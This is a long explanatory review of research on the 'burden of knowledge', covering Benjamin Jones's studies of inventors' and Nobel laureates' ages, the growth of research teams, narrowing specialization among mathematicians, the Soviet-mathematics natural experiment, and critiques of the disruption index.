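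The 2022 lecture slides show field switching declining among solo inventors but not among teams. Jones interprets this as a sign that people work together to maintain a breadth they have lost as individuals. But the same pattern would appear if most inventors had not narrowed. Even among solo inventors, the 6 percent figure measures how often they switched fields, which is related to b but not the same quantity.

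### The age at first patent

Patents don't record inventors' education or dates of birth. As a substitute for years of education, Jones used the age at which inventors first applied for a patent. He looked up their birth dates on AnyBirthday.com, which drew on public records and covered 135 million Americans. Searches required a name and a zip code. Jones found a unique match for 56,281 of the 224,152 inventors whose zip codes appeared in the patent data.

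These people were not a random sample of inventors. A patent included the inventor's zip code only if the inventor had not yet assigned the rights when the patent was granted, which was true of about 17 percent of patents. Everyone in the sample had therefore worked independently at least once, and they made up only 7.5 percent of US inventors. The website's coverage probably also varied by state, depending on the rules for access to motor vehicle records. Jones checked how much this mattered and found that the inventors in the sample were about as likely as others to assign their remaining patents to corporations. Team size and specialization also followed trends in the same direction as in the full data, though the trend in team size was weaker and the trend in specialization was stronger.

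Jones estimated the trend in age from a much smaller group than the 56,281. The database lists no inventors before 1975, so someone's first appearance in it might not be their first patent. Jones therefore kept only people who first appeared in 1985 or later and were between 25 and 35 at the time. Any earlier patent missing from the database would have to date from before they were 25. That left 6,541 people, with an average age of 31.0.

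Inventors' average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Among people aged 23 to 33 the rise was 0.53 years, and in the 2004 draft the trend is 0.6. The trend hardly changed when Jones controlled for field, ownership and team size, and it was close to one he had found in the ages at which Nobel laureates made their discoveries. However, age varied far more between individuals than between generations, and the year of application explained less than 1 percent of the variation. Jones also found no rise in average age within age groups that began at 35.

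Part of the increase may come from the baby boom. American births rose during most of the 1950s and fell sharply between 1964 and 1973. The population aged 25 to 35 therefore had more people near the younger end of the range in 1985, and more near the older end by 1999. The average age of new inventors in this range would have risen somewhat even if nobody had trained for longer. The 2005 paper does not control for this, although Jones's 2022 lecture lists an aging population as a possible explanation for the rising age of great inventors.

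### Differences between fields

Inventors received their first patent at nearly the same average age in every field. Among those who first patented between the ages of 23 and 33, the average was 29.1 for furniture, 28.9 for information storage, 29.5 for organic compounds and 29.7 for nuclear technology and X-rays. The highest average in any of the 36 categories was 31.1, but that category included only 12 people.

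Jones considers the similarity across fields striking support for his prediction, since without the model one would expect a nuclear engineer to need longer to prepare than a furniture designer. The support is weaker than it looks because the sample includes only people between 23 and 33, which limits how much the averages can differ. If first patents were spread evenly over those ages in every field, each field would average about 28, however much there was to learn. Jones found nearly equal ages in other age ranges too, but any narrow range has this effect. The data also don't show how people spent the years before their first patent. A furniture designer might have spent them acquiring broad expertise, as the model implies, or doing something else.

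Team size varied much more, from an average of 1.41 inventors for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs. To test whether larger teams went with deeper knowledge, Jones counted the patents in each patent's citation tree, which includes the earlier patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. This count is a rough measure of how much knowledge the invention builds on. He took its logarithm so that a few enormous trees would not dominate, and compared each patent with others from the same year.

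Patents with larger trees generally had more inventors. In the simplest comparison, a patent with a tree one standard deviation larger than average had about 0.15 more inventors than a patent with an average tree, and a patent with a tree three standard deviations above average had about 0.4 more than one with a tree two above. The pattern held within fields as well as between them. Jones found that larger teams tended to cite fewer patents, so citing more does not seem to explain their larger trees.

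Tree size had almost no relation to the age at first patent. An increase of one standard deviation went with a delay of at most 0.1 years, which disappeared when Jones controlled for the number of patents cited directly. The model implies this result if the trees measure depth, but Jones acknowledges that one would also find it if they measured depth badly.

Solo inventors whose patents had larger trees were slightly less likely to switch fields, by about 0.7 percentage points per standard deviation of tree size in the simplest comparison. Jones puts less weight on this result because the database has no citations for patents granted before 1975, so each tree contains only the recent part of the knowledge behind an invention. A large tree may mean that a field is deep, or only that inventors have recently been patenting a lot in it. People have good reason to stay in a field where invention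 is going well, even if they had to learn little to enter it.

### What the results imply together

Jones accepts that each finding could have another explanation, but argues that the burden of knowledge explains them all. The most important part of his case is that inventors spend longer in education yet have narrower expertise. If inventors learn more in total than earlier generations did (b × D rises) while each covers a smaller area (b falls), then D must have risen. If inventors had specialized for some other reason while the frontier stayed where it was, they would have needed less education than before.

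The logic is sound, but both of its premises rest on indirect measures. People might apply for their first patent later without having learned more, because degree programs have become slower or because they wait longer for a job in which they can invent. The evidence of narrowing comes only from solo inventors. Jones finds some support outside the patent data, in the age at which Americans completed their doctorates. It rose in every major field between 1967 and 1986 because students spent longer in their programs, but this too measures time spent in training, not how much students learned.

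Jones also used the results to address why the number of patents per American research worker had fallen by about half since 1975. The time between an inventor's successive patents showed no clear trend over the same years. It became shorter in 19 of the 36 categories and longer in 11, including drugs and biotechnology. So inventors were putting their names on new patents about as often as before, but sharing each one with more colleagues.

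Jones's figures suggest that the growth of teams explains only part of the fall, though he considers it roughly large enough to account for all of it. At the American rate of increase, the average team grew by about half between 1975 and 1999, which would reduce the number of patents per inventor by about a third. The rest may come from a growing share of researchers who do work that nobody patents, a possibility Jones raises.

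In the 2004 draft, Jones also considers the time between an inventor's patents. If inventors need more help with their ideas, each should be invited to join more of other people's projects, so the time between their patents should shorten. If it doesn't, each inventor must be having fewer ideas of their own. Narrower expertise can explain this in the model, because it gives inventors less to build on, but inventors would also have fewer ideas if the good ones were running out.

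### The published version

Jones (2009), published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, again under the same title, reverses the order of the argument. In 2005 he derived six predictions from the model and then tested them. In 2009 he first presents six facts about inventors and then offers the model to show how they can arise together. This is a more modest claim, because fitting a model to known facts is easier than predicting them. Kellogg School of Management's *Faculty Biographies* page for Jones links to the article's data and programs, so other researchers can check the facts without accepting the model.

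Jones also explains longer education differently in the summary of the 2009 article. In 2005, he said that inventors could respond to a growing burden by narrowing their expertise, and he attributed longer education to rising incomes. In 2009, he lists both longer education and narrower expertise as ways inventors can compensate. He also compares fields more cautiously. In the 2005 summary he wrote that education "will not vary across fields", and in the 2009 summary that age at first invention "shows little variation".

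The published summary also gives more prominence to economic growth, offering the burden of knowledge as an explanation for why productivity growth did not accelerate during the twentieth century despite an enormous expansion in research effort. Jones had noted in 2005 that narrower expertise and a shortage of good ideas would both reduce what each inventor produces, so a fall in productivity alone does not show which is the cause. Trends in age, team size and field switching are better evidence of a burden of knowledge, because a shortage of ideas would not obviously cause any of them. But they do not rule out such a shortage, and Jones left it to future research to design a precise test for one using data on individual inventors.

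## The age at which scientists make major contributions, 2005 to 2026

Jones could follow first patents for only about fifteen years, which is too short to show how careers changed as science grew. To cover a whole century, Jones (2005) compared 544 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics with 286 inventors from two almanacs of technology in *Age and Great Invention*, which appeared in a journal in 2010. He used each person's age when they did the work, since prizes often come decades later.

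Very young achievers were rare in both groups. Only 7 percent of the achievers had done their great work by 26, the age at which Einstein and Dirac made major contributions. About 42 percent of the achievements came in people's thirties, 30 percent in their forties and 14 percent after fifty.

The average age at the time of a major contribution rose by 5.8 years per century among laureates and 4.9 among inventors. When Jones compared people from the same field and country of birth, both increases grew to about 8 years per century. A shift in great work toward fields and countries where people achieve young had hidden part of the increase. The almanacs are a useful check on the prize data because only 7 percent of the people appear in both groups, and an inventor doesn't have to live long enough to receive an award to be listed in an almanac.

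### Later starts or an older population

As with first patents, an aging population could explain part of the rise. If 60 percent of adults are under 40 and each is twice as likely to make a great discovery as an older adult, people under 40 make 75 percent of the discoveries. If their share of the adult population falls to 40 percent, they make only 57 percent, even though each is as productive as before.

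Jones first compared scientists with athletes, who live in the same aging population but play by fixed rules and so do not have more to learn each generation. The ages at which baseball players won Most Valuable Player awards and track and field athletes broke world records showed no trend. But athletes are a weak comparison because none of them won the award or broke a record after 40, while about 41 percent of the great discoveries and inventions came after that age. A growing number of people over 40 therefore could not have affected the athletes' average.

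His main test was a statistical model. The probability that a person of age a made a given discovery in year t is

P(a, t) = p(a, t) × x(a, t) ÷ [sum of p × x over all ages]

where p is the share of the population at that age, which Jones took from the US census, and x is innovation potential, the relative tendency of people at that age to produce great work. He built x from two S-shaped curves. One rises as people finish their training, and the other falls in later life. He let both curves shift over the century and fitted them to 294 American-born achievers.

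Jones found a change only in how early in life people become able to produce major work. The average age at which they began producing it rose from about 23 in 1900 to about 31 in 2000, and the age of peak potential rose from about 30 to nearly 40. Population aging accounts for the growing number of achievements by people past middle age, but it could not explain the decline in achievements by young people. Better health or a growing value of experience would have raised potential late in life, and Jones found no sign of that.

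He got similar results whether he took p from the whole population, from people in work or from scientists and engineers, though the census sample for 1900 contains only 56 scientists and engineers. The size of the shift is much less certain than its direction. With the figures for scientists and engineers, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 14 years per century.

Jones also calculated that lifetime innovation potential fell by 30 percent over the century. This figure depends on an extra assumption, because the model only compares productivity at different ages. If middle-aged scientists had become more productive while young ones had not changed, the data would look the same.

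### Why anyone would start later

To explain the delay, Jones imagined a researcher who studies until age E, producing nothing, and then works until age T. The researcher chooses E to make lifetime output as large as possible:

output = f(E) × ∫ g(a) da, from a = E to a = T

Here f(E) is how productive that much education makes someone, and g(a) is natural ability at age a. At the best choice of E,

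f′(E) ÷ f(E) = g(E) ÷ ∫ g(a) da, from a = E to a = T

The left side is the percentage gain in productivity from studying a little longer, and the right side is the percentage of remaining lifetime ability that the extra study would use up.

If education becomes twice as valuable at every level, f and f′ both double, their ratio stays the same, and people study for as long as before. But if students must first spend k more years on preliminaries that do not yet help them discover anything, the whole curve f moves k years to the right, and people study longer. They extend their studies by less than k years because each additional year takes up a larger share of their remaining career. Each generation therefore trains for longer but still starts work less prepared relative to the frontier.

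In this model, studying takes time but no money, so rising incomes do not make it more attractive. Longer training is therefore fairly good evidence of a growing burden of knowledge, which it is not in Jones's model of inventors. Real students, however, spend money on their studies as well as time.

Jones found that laureates' age at their highest degree, nearly always a doctorate, rose by about four years per century, or half the estimated delay. Training after the degree may explain some of the rest. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics, recalled learning crystallography and solid-state physics at Bell Labs after finishing his doctorate.

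### Laureates by field

*Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) examined how the age at which Nobel laureates did their prize-winning work changed within each science. Bruce Weinberg, an economist, had previously studied the creative careers of painters and economists. The data cover the 525 people who won Nobel Prizes in physics (182), chemistry (153) and medicine (190) up to 2008. The table gives laureates' average age when they did their prize-winning work.

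| Field | Work done before 1905 | Work done after 1985 | Increase in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 13.4 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 7.4 |

Earlier researchers assumed that each science has its own fixed age of peak creativity, with physicists the youngest. Jones and Weinberg found that changes over time accounted for about five times as much of the variation in age as differences between fields, though most of the variation was between individuals.

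The figures for recent work probably overstate the increase in age. Work done after 1985 is in the data only if it won a prize by 2008, so the committees must have recognized it within 23 years. Later prizes will add laureates from the same period, who will tend to have been young when they did the work, because older scientists are less likely to live long enough to win. The averages after 1985 are also based on few laureates, and the one for physics has a standard error of 3.2 years. When Jones and Weinberg started from 1980 instead, the average for physics was 48.

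Prizes awarded since then suggest a smaller rise. In *The age at which Nobel Prize research is conducted*, Bjørk (2019) averaged each laureate's age over all the papers cited in the scientific background documents that the Nobel Foundation now publishes with each prize. The averages were 42.0 in physics and 43.9 in economics for prizes since 1995, 46.5 in chemistry since 2000 and 45.1 in medicine since 2006. An earlier study that Bjørk cites found averages of 35.4 in physics, 38.3 in chemistry and 41.9 in medicine for the prizes of 1901 to 1950, so the increase was about seven years in physics, eight in chemistry and three in medicine.

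Bjørk's average for physics is eight years below Jones and Weinberg's, mostly because the two studies group laureates differently. Bjørk's physicists had waited an average of 23.5 years for their prizes, so much of their work dates from before 1985. For matching years, Bjørk found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of ages. AARP, an American organization for older people, gave an average of slightly over 50 for physics in 2017, citing Weinberg's research.

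Jones and Weinberg found that laureates whose work had an important theoretical component did it 4.4 years earlier on average than other laureates, and that each additional year of age at the highest degree was associated with a delay of 0.3 years. Each factor predicted the age of achievement independently of the other.

These associations explain less of the trend than one might expect. If laureates now finish their degrees four years later than they did a century ago, a delay of 0.3 years for each of those four years adds up to only 1.2 years. The true effect could be larger, because people who finish late for personal reasons, such as illness or military service, may catch up in a way that a whole generation with more to learn cannot. Jones and Weinberg do not claim to have identified causes.

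### The reversal in physics

The share of Nobel laureates in chemistry who had done their prize-winning work by age 40 fell steadily, from about two-thirds in 1900 to almost none in 2000. In medicine, prize-winning work before age 30 became less common, but the share of laureates who had done theirs by 40 showed no clear trend.

In physics, by contrast, the share of laureates who did their prize-winning work by age 30 rose to a peak of 31 percent in 1923, and the share who did it by 40 rose to a peak of 78 percent in 1934. The rise coincided with the development of quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at the atomic scale, between 1900 and 1927. Werner Heisenberg wrote his first paper on it at 23, and Pauli and Dirac did prize-winning work at 25 and 26. Both shares then fell, and by 2000 only 19 percent of laureates had done theirs by 40.

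Physicists started making major contributions at younger ages, which should not have happened if the burden of knowledge only ever grew. Jones and Weinberg suggest that the burden shrank for a time because quantum mechanics made some of the old physics less useful. Newcomers could work on the most important problems without first learning everything their older colleagues knew. Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, and he transformed physics within the next four years.

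To test the idea with data unrelated to the prizes, Jones and Weinberg took the 100 most-cited papers from each year and field and calculated the average age of the earlier work each one cited. They subtracted the average for sciences outside the three Nobel fields to remove trends common to all of science. By this measure, references in physics were most recent in 1935. When they followed individual physicists over time, they found the same shift toward recent work, with a peak around 1920. Established researchers had therefore changed what they drew on, so newcomers with different habits do not fully explain the shift.

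Physics also became more theoretical in these years. The theoretical share of prize-winning work peaked at 46 percent in 1933, and theorists did such work 4.4 years younger than everyone else on average. But even a rise from zero to 46 percent would lower the average age by only about two years. Jones and Weinberg also find the reversal when they look at theorists and other physicists separately.

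The citations are weaker evidence about what newcomers had to know. Scientists seldom cite what they learned from textbooks, and Dirac's work relied on Hamiltonian mechanics, which dates from the nineteenth century. References to recent papers show where physicists found their problems and methods, but not everything they had studied. The timing is also uncertain, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the peak in achievement by age 30 runs from 1905 to 1942. No other field in the data went through a comparable episode.

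Still, a revolution that replaces old knowledge most naturally explains why young achievers, recent references and early doctorates all became more common at the same time. Jones pointed out in 2005 that scientists tend to find Thomas Kuhn's view of science as a series of revolutions pessimistic, because it implies that their current theories are wrong. For newcomers it may be the more optimistic view, since steady accumulation would leave each generation with more to learn.

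The episode also shows that the burden of knowledge is different from a theory's distance from common sense. Quantum mechanics is much further from common sense than the physics it displaced, yet young people reached the frontier sooner.

### Mathematicians and economists

Laureates are few and exceptional, so studies of larger groups are useful. In *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, Brendel and Schweitzer (2019) collected the records of 48,851 researchers who had published in ten leading mathematics journals over 64 years, and added years of birth from public sources. The average age at which mathematicians first published in one of these journals rose significantly. Single-author articles also came to cite more earlier work, as one would expect if each mathematician had to know more of it.

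Mathematics is a good place to look for a burden of knowledge because a proof stays valid. Cui, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, found that mathematicians cite the oldest literature of any field they compared, about 13 years old on average, compared with about seven years for computer scientists. Most mathematicians also need no laboratory, so the rising cost of equipment is unlikely to delay them.

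Mathematicians may still publish their first paper in a leading journal at a later age for reasons unrelated to learning. If many more people compete for limited pages, mathematicians may need more attempts to get a paper accepted. A better test would use the age at which they first published anything that later proved important, in any journal.

Economics shows a similar trend. *The Demographic and Research Styles of Economics Writing* (2025) reports that the average age of authors in three leading journals rose almost steadily from the 1960s to the 2020s. That average would also rise if older economists kept publishing for longer, so it is weaker evidence about newcomers than Brendel and Schweitzer's figures.

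### Waiting for prizes, grants and jobs

The age at which scientists receive prizes, which news reports often give, has risen much faster than the age at which they do the work. According to *Turing Award elites revisited* (2021), winners of computer science's highest award were mostly about 40 before 1987 and about 70 after 2002. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* (2023) reports that the average wait for a science Nobel has nearly doubled in 60 years. *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) projected that, if the trend continued, laureates' average age at the award would reach life expectancy by the end of this century.

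In medicine, most of the recent increase in Nobel laureates' age at the award seems to come from longer waits for the prize. Akst's *When Nobel Laureates Earn Their Awards* describes a comparison by Robert Redelmeier and David Naylor, who found that laureates of 1983 to 2015 were 7.6 years older at the award than those of 1950 to 1982, but had done their research at about the same age. Longer waits cannot explain the trends that Jones found, because he measured scientists' ages when they did the work. They may even hide part of the increase in age at discovery, since people who make their discoveries late in life are more likely to die before they receive the prize.

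Funding is a more serious alternative explanation to the burden of knowledge. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the country's main funder of medical research. The average age at which researchers with doctorates received their first NIH grant as a principal investigator rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004, according to *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008). *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility* (Shiffrin, Börner and Stigler, 2017) reports that the share of principal investigators aged 36 or under fell from nearly 18 percent in 1980 to about 3 percent in 2010.

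Shiffrin and colleagues think that growing specialization is very likely one of the causes, because people need longer to master even a narrow area. But grant reviewers who prefer applicants with long records would produce the same figures. If funding were the whole cause, people who need little money for their research would not be achieving later, yet Jones found a substantial increase in the age of achievement among economics laureates, and Brendel and Schweitzer found an increase among mathematicians. Funding could still add to the delay in medicine, and comparing young applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would show how much.

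Scientists may also make discoveries later because they have to wait for a permanent job after they finish learning. In many fields they now spend years as postdoctoral researchers, on temporary contracts in someone else's laboratory. Researchers can't tell from scientists' ages at the doctorate or first professorship whether they are still learning in those years or only waiting, but they could find out by studying periods of rapid hiring. If waiting for jobs delays discoveries, people whom universities hired young in such periods should also have made their discoveries young. If the burden of knowledge is the cause, they should have made their discoveries no earlier than others, despite getting jobs early. Researchers could likewise use records of appointments in the 1920s to check whether young physicists simply found jobs more easily then.

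Artificial intelligence may change how long scientists take to become independent. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities while contracting scientific attention* describes an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI became research leaders 1.4 years earlier than those who did not. The scientists who adopted AI may already have been more ambitious or better funded, so the gap doesn't show that they had less to learn.

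### Older scientists and an older workforce

The scientific workforce has aged faster than the American workforce as a whole. A study quoted by the blog Nintil found that general aging accounted for only 13 percent of the rise in scientists' average age. The study also found that the age distribution of scientists was far from stable. If people kept entering and leaving science at 2008 rates, the average age would rise by another 2.3 years.

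An older workforce could affect which discoveries scientists make as well as when they make them. In May 2026, Cui, Evans and two colleagues published in *Science* an analysis of 12.5 million scientists, and Steimer describes their findings in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (2026). As their careers went on, scientists became more likely to link previously unconnected work and less likely to write papers that displaced older ideas. The average age of the work they cited also rose by about one month for each year of their careers.

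The finding about displaced ideas depends on the disruption index, a number computed from later citations to a paper:

D = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. The idea is that people stop citing the older work once a new paper has replaced it.

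Larrègue and Gingras (2026) object in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that citation habits can produce a high score without any breakthrough. A paper scores 0.33 if only three later papers count towards its score, two that cite it but not its references and one that cites both. In the data behind the *Science* article, Iraq (57.5 percent) and Nigeria (56 percent) had the largest shares of papers with positive scores. China's share was 26.9 percent, although its authors had been publishing for about as long on average as those in Iraq and Nigeria. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that authors in small research systems may cite local work instead of widely known references.

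They also dispute the claim that American science aged because, after 1994, universities could no longer force professors to retire. The *Science* article compared the ages of references in American and British papers and found a gap of about 0.3 years, which was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999. Larrègue and Gingras extended the comparison and found that references had been getting older in both countries since well before 1994. In another database, the average age of references for 1995 to 2024 was 10 years in the United States and 9.9 in Britain.

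The decline with career age also appears in measures other than the disruption index. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) argues that the index may mostly detect papers that generalize earlier work, and proposes other measures, including one for work that lays new foundations. All of them fell with career age, though those closest to the disruption index fell most.

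The decline also varies between scientists. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly scientists enter new fields as they publish more, and followed 87,419 people with careers of at least 40 years. The quarter who moved between fields most were about as likely to write highly disruptive papers late in their careers as the quarter who moved least were at the start of theirs. This comparison again relies on the disruption index, and people who move between fields may differ from specialists in other ways.

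Research on career age can't establish whether the burden of knowledge has grown, because it counts years from a scientist's first publication. Someone who first publishes at 32 starts with the same career age as someone who first publishes at 24, so the measure doesn't show whether scientists are starting later. If scientists do their most original work early in their careers, a later start does not by itself keep them from doing it, unless originality depends on being young rather than new to a field. To separate the effects of youth and newness, researchers would need to add birth years to these records and compare people of different ages who entered the same field in the same year.

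## Larger teams and narrower careers, 2007 to 2026

A scientist who can't learn everything a project requires can work with people who know the rest. In Jones's model, teams therefore grow as individuals specialize, and in most fields they have grown a great deal. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, cite a 2007 study by Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi of 19.9 million papers from five decades and 2.1 million patents. The study found that teams grew in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering, all 54 fields of social science, and 24 of 27 fields of the arts and humanities.

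The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 around 2000. Social scientists wrote 17.5 percent of their papers in teams in 1955 and 51.5 percent in 2000. In science and engineering, team papers received 1.7 times as many citations as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s the most cited papers were more likely to have a single author, but by 2000 a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations. Excluding authors' citations of their own work made little difference, though a paper with five authors also has five people to present it at conferences and recommend it to colleagues.

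In the arts and humanities, however, single authors still wrote over 90 percent of papers. Historians also inherit a growing literature, so that growth alone is not enough to produce teams. Their ideas may seldom require broader knowledge than one person has.

### Other reasons for larger teams

Costly equipment is the most obvious alternative to the burden of knowledge as an explanation for larger teams, but it can't fully explain their growth. Physicists who need a particle accelerator have to work together however much each of them knows. In the social sciences, however, most researchers need little equipment, and teams grew almost as fast. Even in mathematics, the share of papers written by teams rose from 19 to 57 percent, and the average number of authors rose from 1.22 to 1.84.

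Authorship customs may also have changed. Agrawal and colleagues note that people who would once have been thanked in the acknowledgments, especially in laboratories, are now often listed as coauthors. That would make teams look larger without any change in who did the work. Patents offer a partial check, because US law counts only people who helped conceive an invention as its inventors. Jones found that teams of inventors still grew.

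Pressure to publish is harder to rule out. A researcher who needs a certain number of papers for promotion takes less risk with a share in several projects than with one project of their own. Suppose four people who each write one paper a year agree to add one another's names. Each can list four papers a year, and the average team has grown from one to four, but nobody has learned or done anything different. Email and cheaper travel could also have increased collaboration in every field.

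These causes can all operate at once, but they call for different policies. If scientists collaborate because no one person knows enough, a single reviewer may not know enough to judge their grant application either, so team review may make sense. If they collaborate to share an accelerator, one reviewer may be enough, since judging the proposal doesn't require the machine. Both causes increase the number of authors per paper, so the case for the burden of knowledge also needs evidence that individual scientists have become more specialized.

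### Narrowing among mathematicians

Borjas and Doran looked for that evidence in *Mathematical Reviews*, a database whose editors assign every paper to one of 63 fields and have changed the list very little. Mathematicians who started publishing in the late 1940s worked in about 3.8 fields over the next thirty years, compared with 2.9 for those who started in the late 1970s. People who started between 1945 and 1956 took 18 years on average to reach their third field, and those who started between 1969 and 1980 took about 30. The later groups published slightly more papers, so lower output does not explain the decline.

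The abstract of the same article reports a larger drop, of 40 percent, between scientists who began in 1945 and those who began in 1975. The fall from 3.8 to 2.9 fields is only about 24 percent. The abstract compares two single years while the other figures average several, which may explain part of the gap, but 24 percent is the safer figure. Since everyone has at least one field, the drop can also be measured in additional fields, which fell by about a third, from 2.8 to 1.9.

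One possible cause of the narrowing is the growth of the profession. Adam Smith argued that people specialize more when they have a larger market to sell to. By Borjas and Doran's count, the number of people publishing in the database rose from 26,012 in the 1950s to 196,617 in the 1990s. They compared 44 countries and found that mathematicians in larger national communities worked in fewer fields, but the effect was small. They calculate that a fivefold increase in numbers would reduce the number of fields a mathematician works in during the first twenty years of a career by 0.14. The more than sevenfold increase in their counts would reduce it by only about 0.18. The comparison may understate the effect, because mathematicians also write for readers abroad. Borjas and Doran name the burden of knowledge as a likely cause of the rest of the narrowing, though they did not test it.

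Mathematicians' careers stopped narrowing around 1990, when the number of fields they published in during their first ten years leveled off. It then rose slightly, although there is no sign that they had less to learn. Borjas and Doran attribute the change to coauthorship, which was spreading quickly. Mathematicians were more likely to enter a new field on papers with more authors.

Joint papers are an imperfect guide to what each author knows, as joint patents were for Jones. A mathematician who supplies one proof for a paper on fluid mechanics is counted as working in a new field without necessarily learning any physics. Borjas and Doran found that people who entered a field with coauthors were also more likely to publish in it alone later, so some of them must have learned it, but it is unclear how many. The narrowing of careers may have ended in 1990, or it may have continued while papers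 became a poorer guide to what each author knew.

### The release of Soviet mathematics

The end of the Cold War provides the best test of whether additional knowledge makes teams larger. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but their government restricted their travel and publication, and few foreigners read Russian. Around 1990 the restrictions ended, and mathematicians elsewhere had much more to learn. The increase was uneven because the Soviets had concentrated on some subfields, such as partial differential equations, and done less in others, such as abstract harmonic analysis.

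Agrawal and colleagues ranked 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics by the ratio of Soviet to American papers in the late 1980s. They then compared the top three with the bottom three, excluding every paper with a Soviet author. If the extra knowledge made teams larger, teams should have grown more in the top three. The table gives the average number of authors per paper.

| Subfields | 20 years before 1990 | 20 years after 1990 | Increase |
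|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest Soviet contribution | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Weakest Soviet contribution | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

To allow for lasting differences between subfields and for changes that affected all of them, they fitted the equation

team size = β × (Soviet-rich × after 1990) + subfield effect + year effect + error

Here "Soviet-rich" is 1 for papers in the strongly Soviet subfields and 0 for others, and "after 1990" is 1 for papers published after 1990 and 0 for earlier ones. The coefficient β measures only the extra growth in the Soviet-rich subfields, which was about 8 percent. The gap between the two groups was stable from 1971 to 1990 and then began to widen. It became statistically significant after about eight years and was still growing twenty years later.

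Cheaper email or stronger pressure to publish could explain this pattern only if they had affected these particular subfields, and only after 1990. Competition is a more serious rival explanation. Many Soviet mathematicians emigrated to America and Europe, where they competed for jobs and journal space, and mathematicians already there may have teamed up in response. Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked separately at journals local to Japan, where few of the emigrants went, and found the same pattern. They also found that non-Soviet authors in the Soviet-rich subfields increased their citations of Soviet work more than others did, though the result was not statistically significant under one of the four ways of counting.

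Mathematicians in the Soviet-rich subfields also became more specialized. The number of narrow topics in which they had published over the previous five years fell by 7 percent relative to the comparison group. Among people five years into their careers, the relative fall was 6 percent. When Agrawal and colleagues compared the same individuals before and after 1990, the fall was only 1 percent. One would expect this difference if the burden fell on newcomers, since established mathematicians had finished most of their training before the Soviet work arrived.

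The new knowledge was also an opportunity. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck for twenty years on a problem about how organized sets become disorganized, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a Soviet colleague, Reshetikhin, who told him that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems. Fresh results could draw people into joint projects and keep them in one subfield even if they had no trouble learning what they needed. The experiment shows fairly convincingly that a sudden advance of the frontier leads to larger teams, but it is less clear whether this happens because of the time it takes to learn.

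The main comparison also uses only six of the 33 subfields. The effect shrinks when more subfields are counted as Soviet-rich, and it loses statistical significance when the equation uses the full ranking. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), keeps the main finding. But teams grew by 23 percent even in the subfields with the weakest Soviet contribution, so most of the growth in mathematics had another cause, which could be the ordinary accumulation of knowledge or any of the alternatives.

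### The cost of changing fields

If it takes years to reach a frontier, scientists who change fields should produce weaker work. Hill, Yin and colleagues measured this effect in *The pivot penalty in research* (2025). According to Nature Asia, they used 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015, and calculated how far each one departed from its authors' earlier research. The further people moved, the less impact their new work had. Papers far from their authors' earlier work were harder to publish, received fewer citations and were less likely to rank among the 5 percent most cited. Patents showed a similar pattern.

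A scientist might change subject because their old line of research has failed, in which case weaker work afterward would be little evidence that the move itself was harmful. The COVID-19 pandemic reduces this problem because it gave many successful researchers a reason to change subject at the same time. Papers on COVID-19 generally had high impact, but the impact was much lower for authors whose earlier research was further from the subject.

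Newcomers to a field may lack knowledge, but they also lack a reputation and contacts there, so readers may overlook their good work. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee's report on an earlier version of the paper, suggests that the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer could contribute to the penalty. It also suggests that Hill and colleagues paid too little attention to the benefits of moving. Those benefits may be real, since Lin, Risha and colleagues found that people who kept entering new fields stayed unusually disruptive late in their careers.

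Specializing brings rewards within fields too. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) reconstructed the earlier publications of randomly chosen authors. A paper's citation score was about 8 percent higher when the author had one standard deviation more previous work in its subfield. One standard deviation more breadth in the author's earlier work went with a score 2 percent higher, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Scientists therefore have a reason to specialize even if they could learn more.

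### What large teams produce

Specialists who combine their knowledge may produce different results from one broadly educated person. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) examined more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*. The final article, published in *Nature* in 2019, covered 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019).

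The disruption index is high when later authors cite a paper without the work it built on, and low when they cite both. Two well-known physics papers with similar numbers of citations show the difference. Later authors mostly cite a paper by Bak and colleagues on self-organized criticality without earlier work, because it opened a new line of research. They nearly always cite a paper by Davis and colleagues on Bose–Einstein condensation, an unusual state of very cold matter, along with its predecessors. Davis and colleagues had produced a condensate in sodium just after others produced one in rubidium, and the work won a share of a Nobel Prize.

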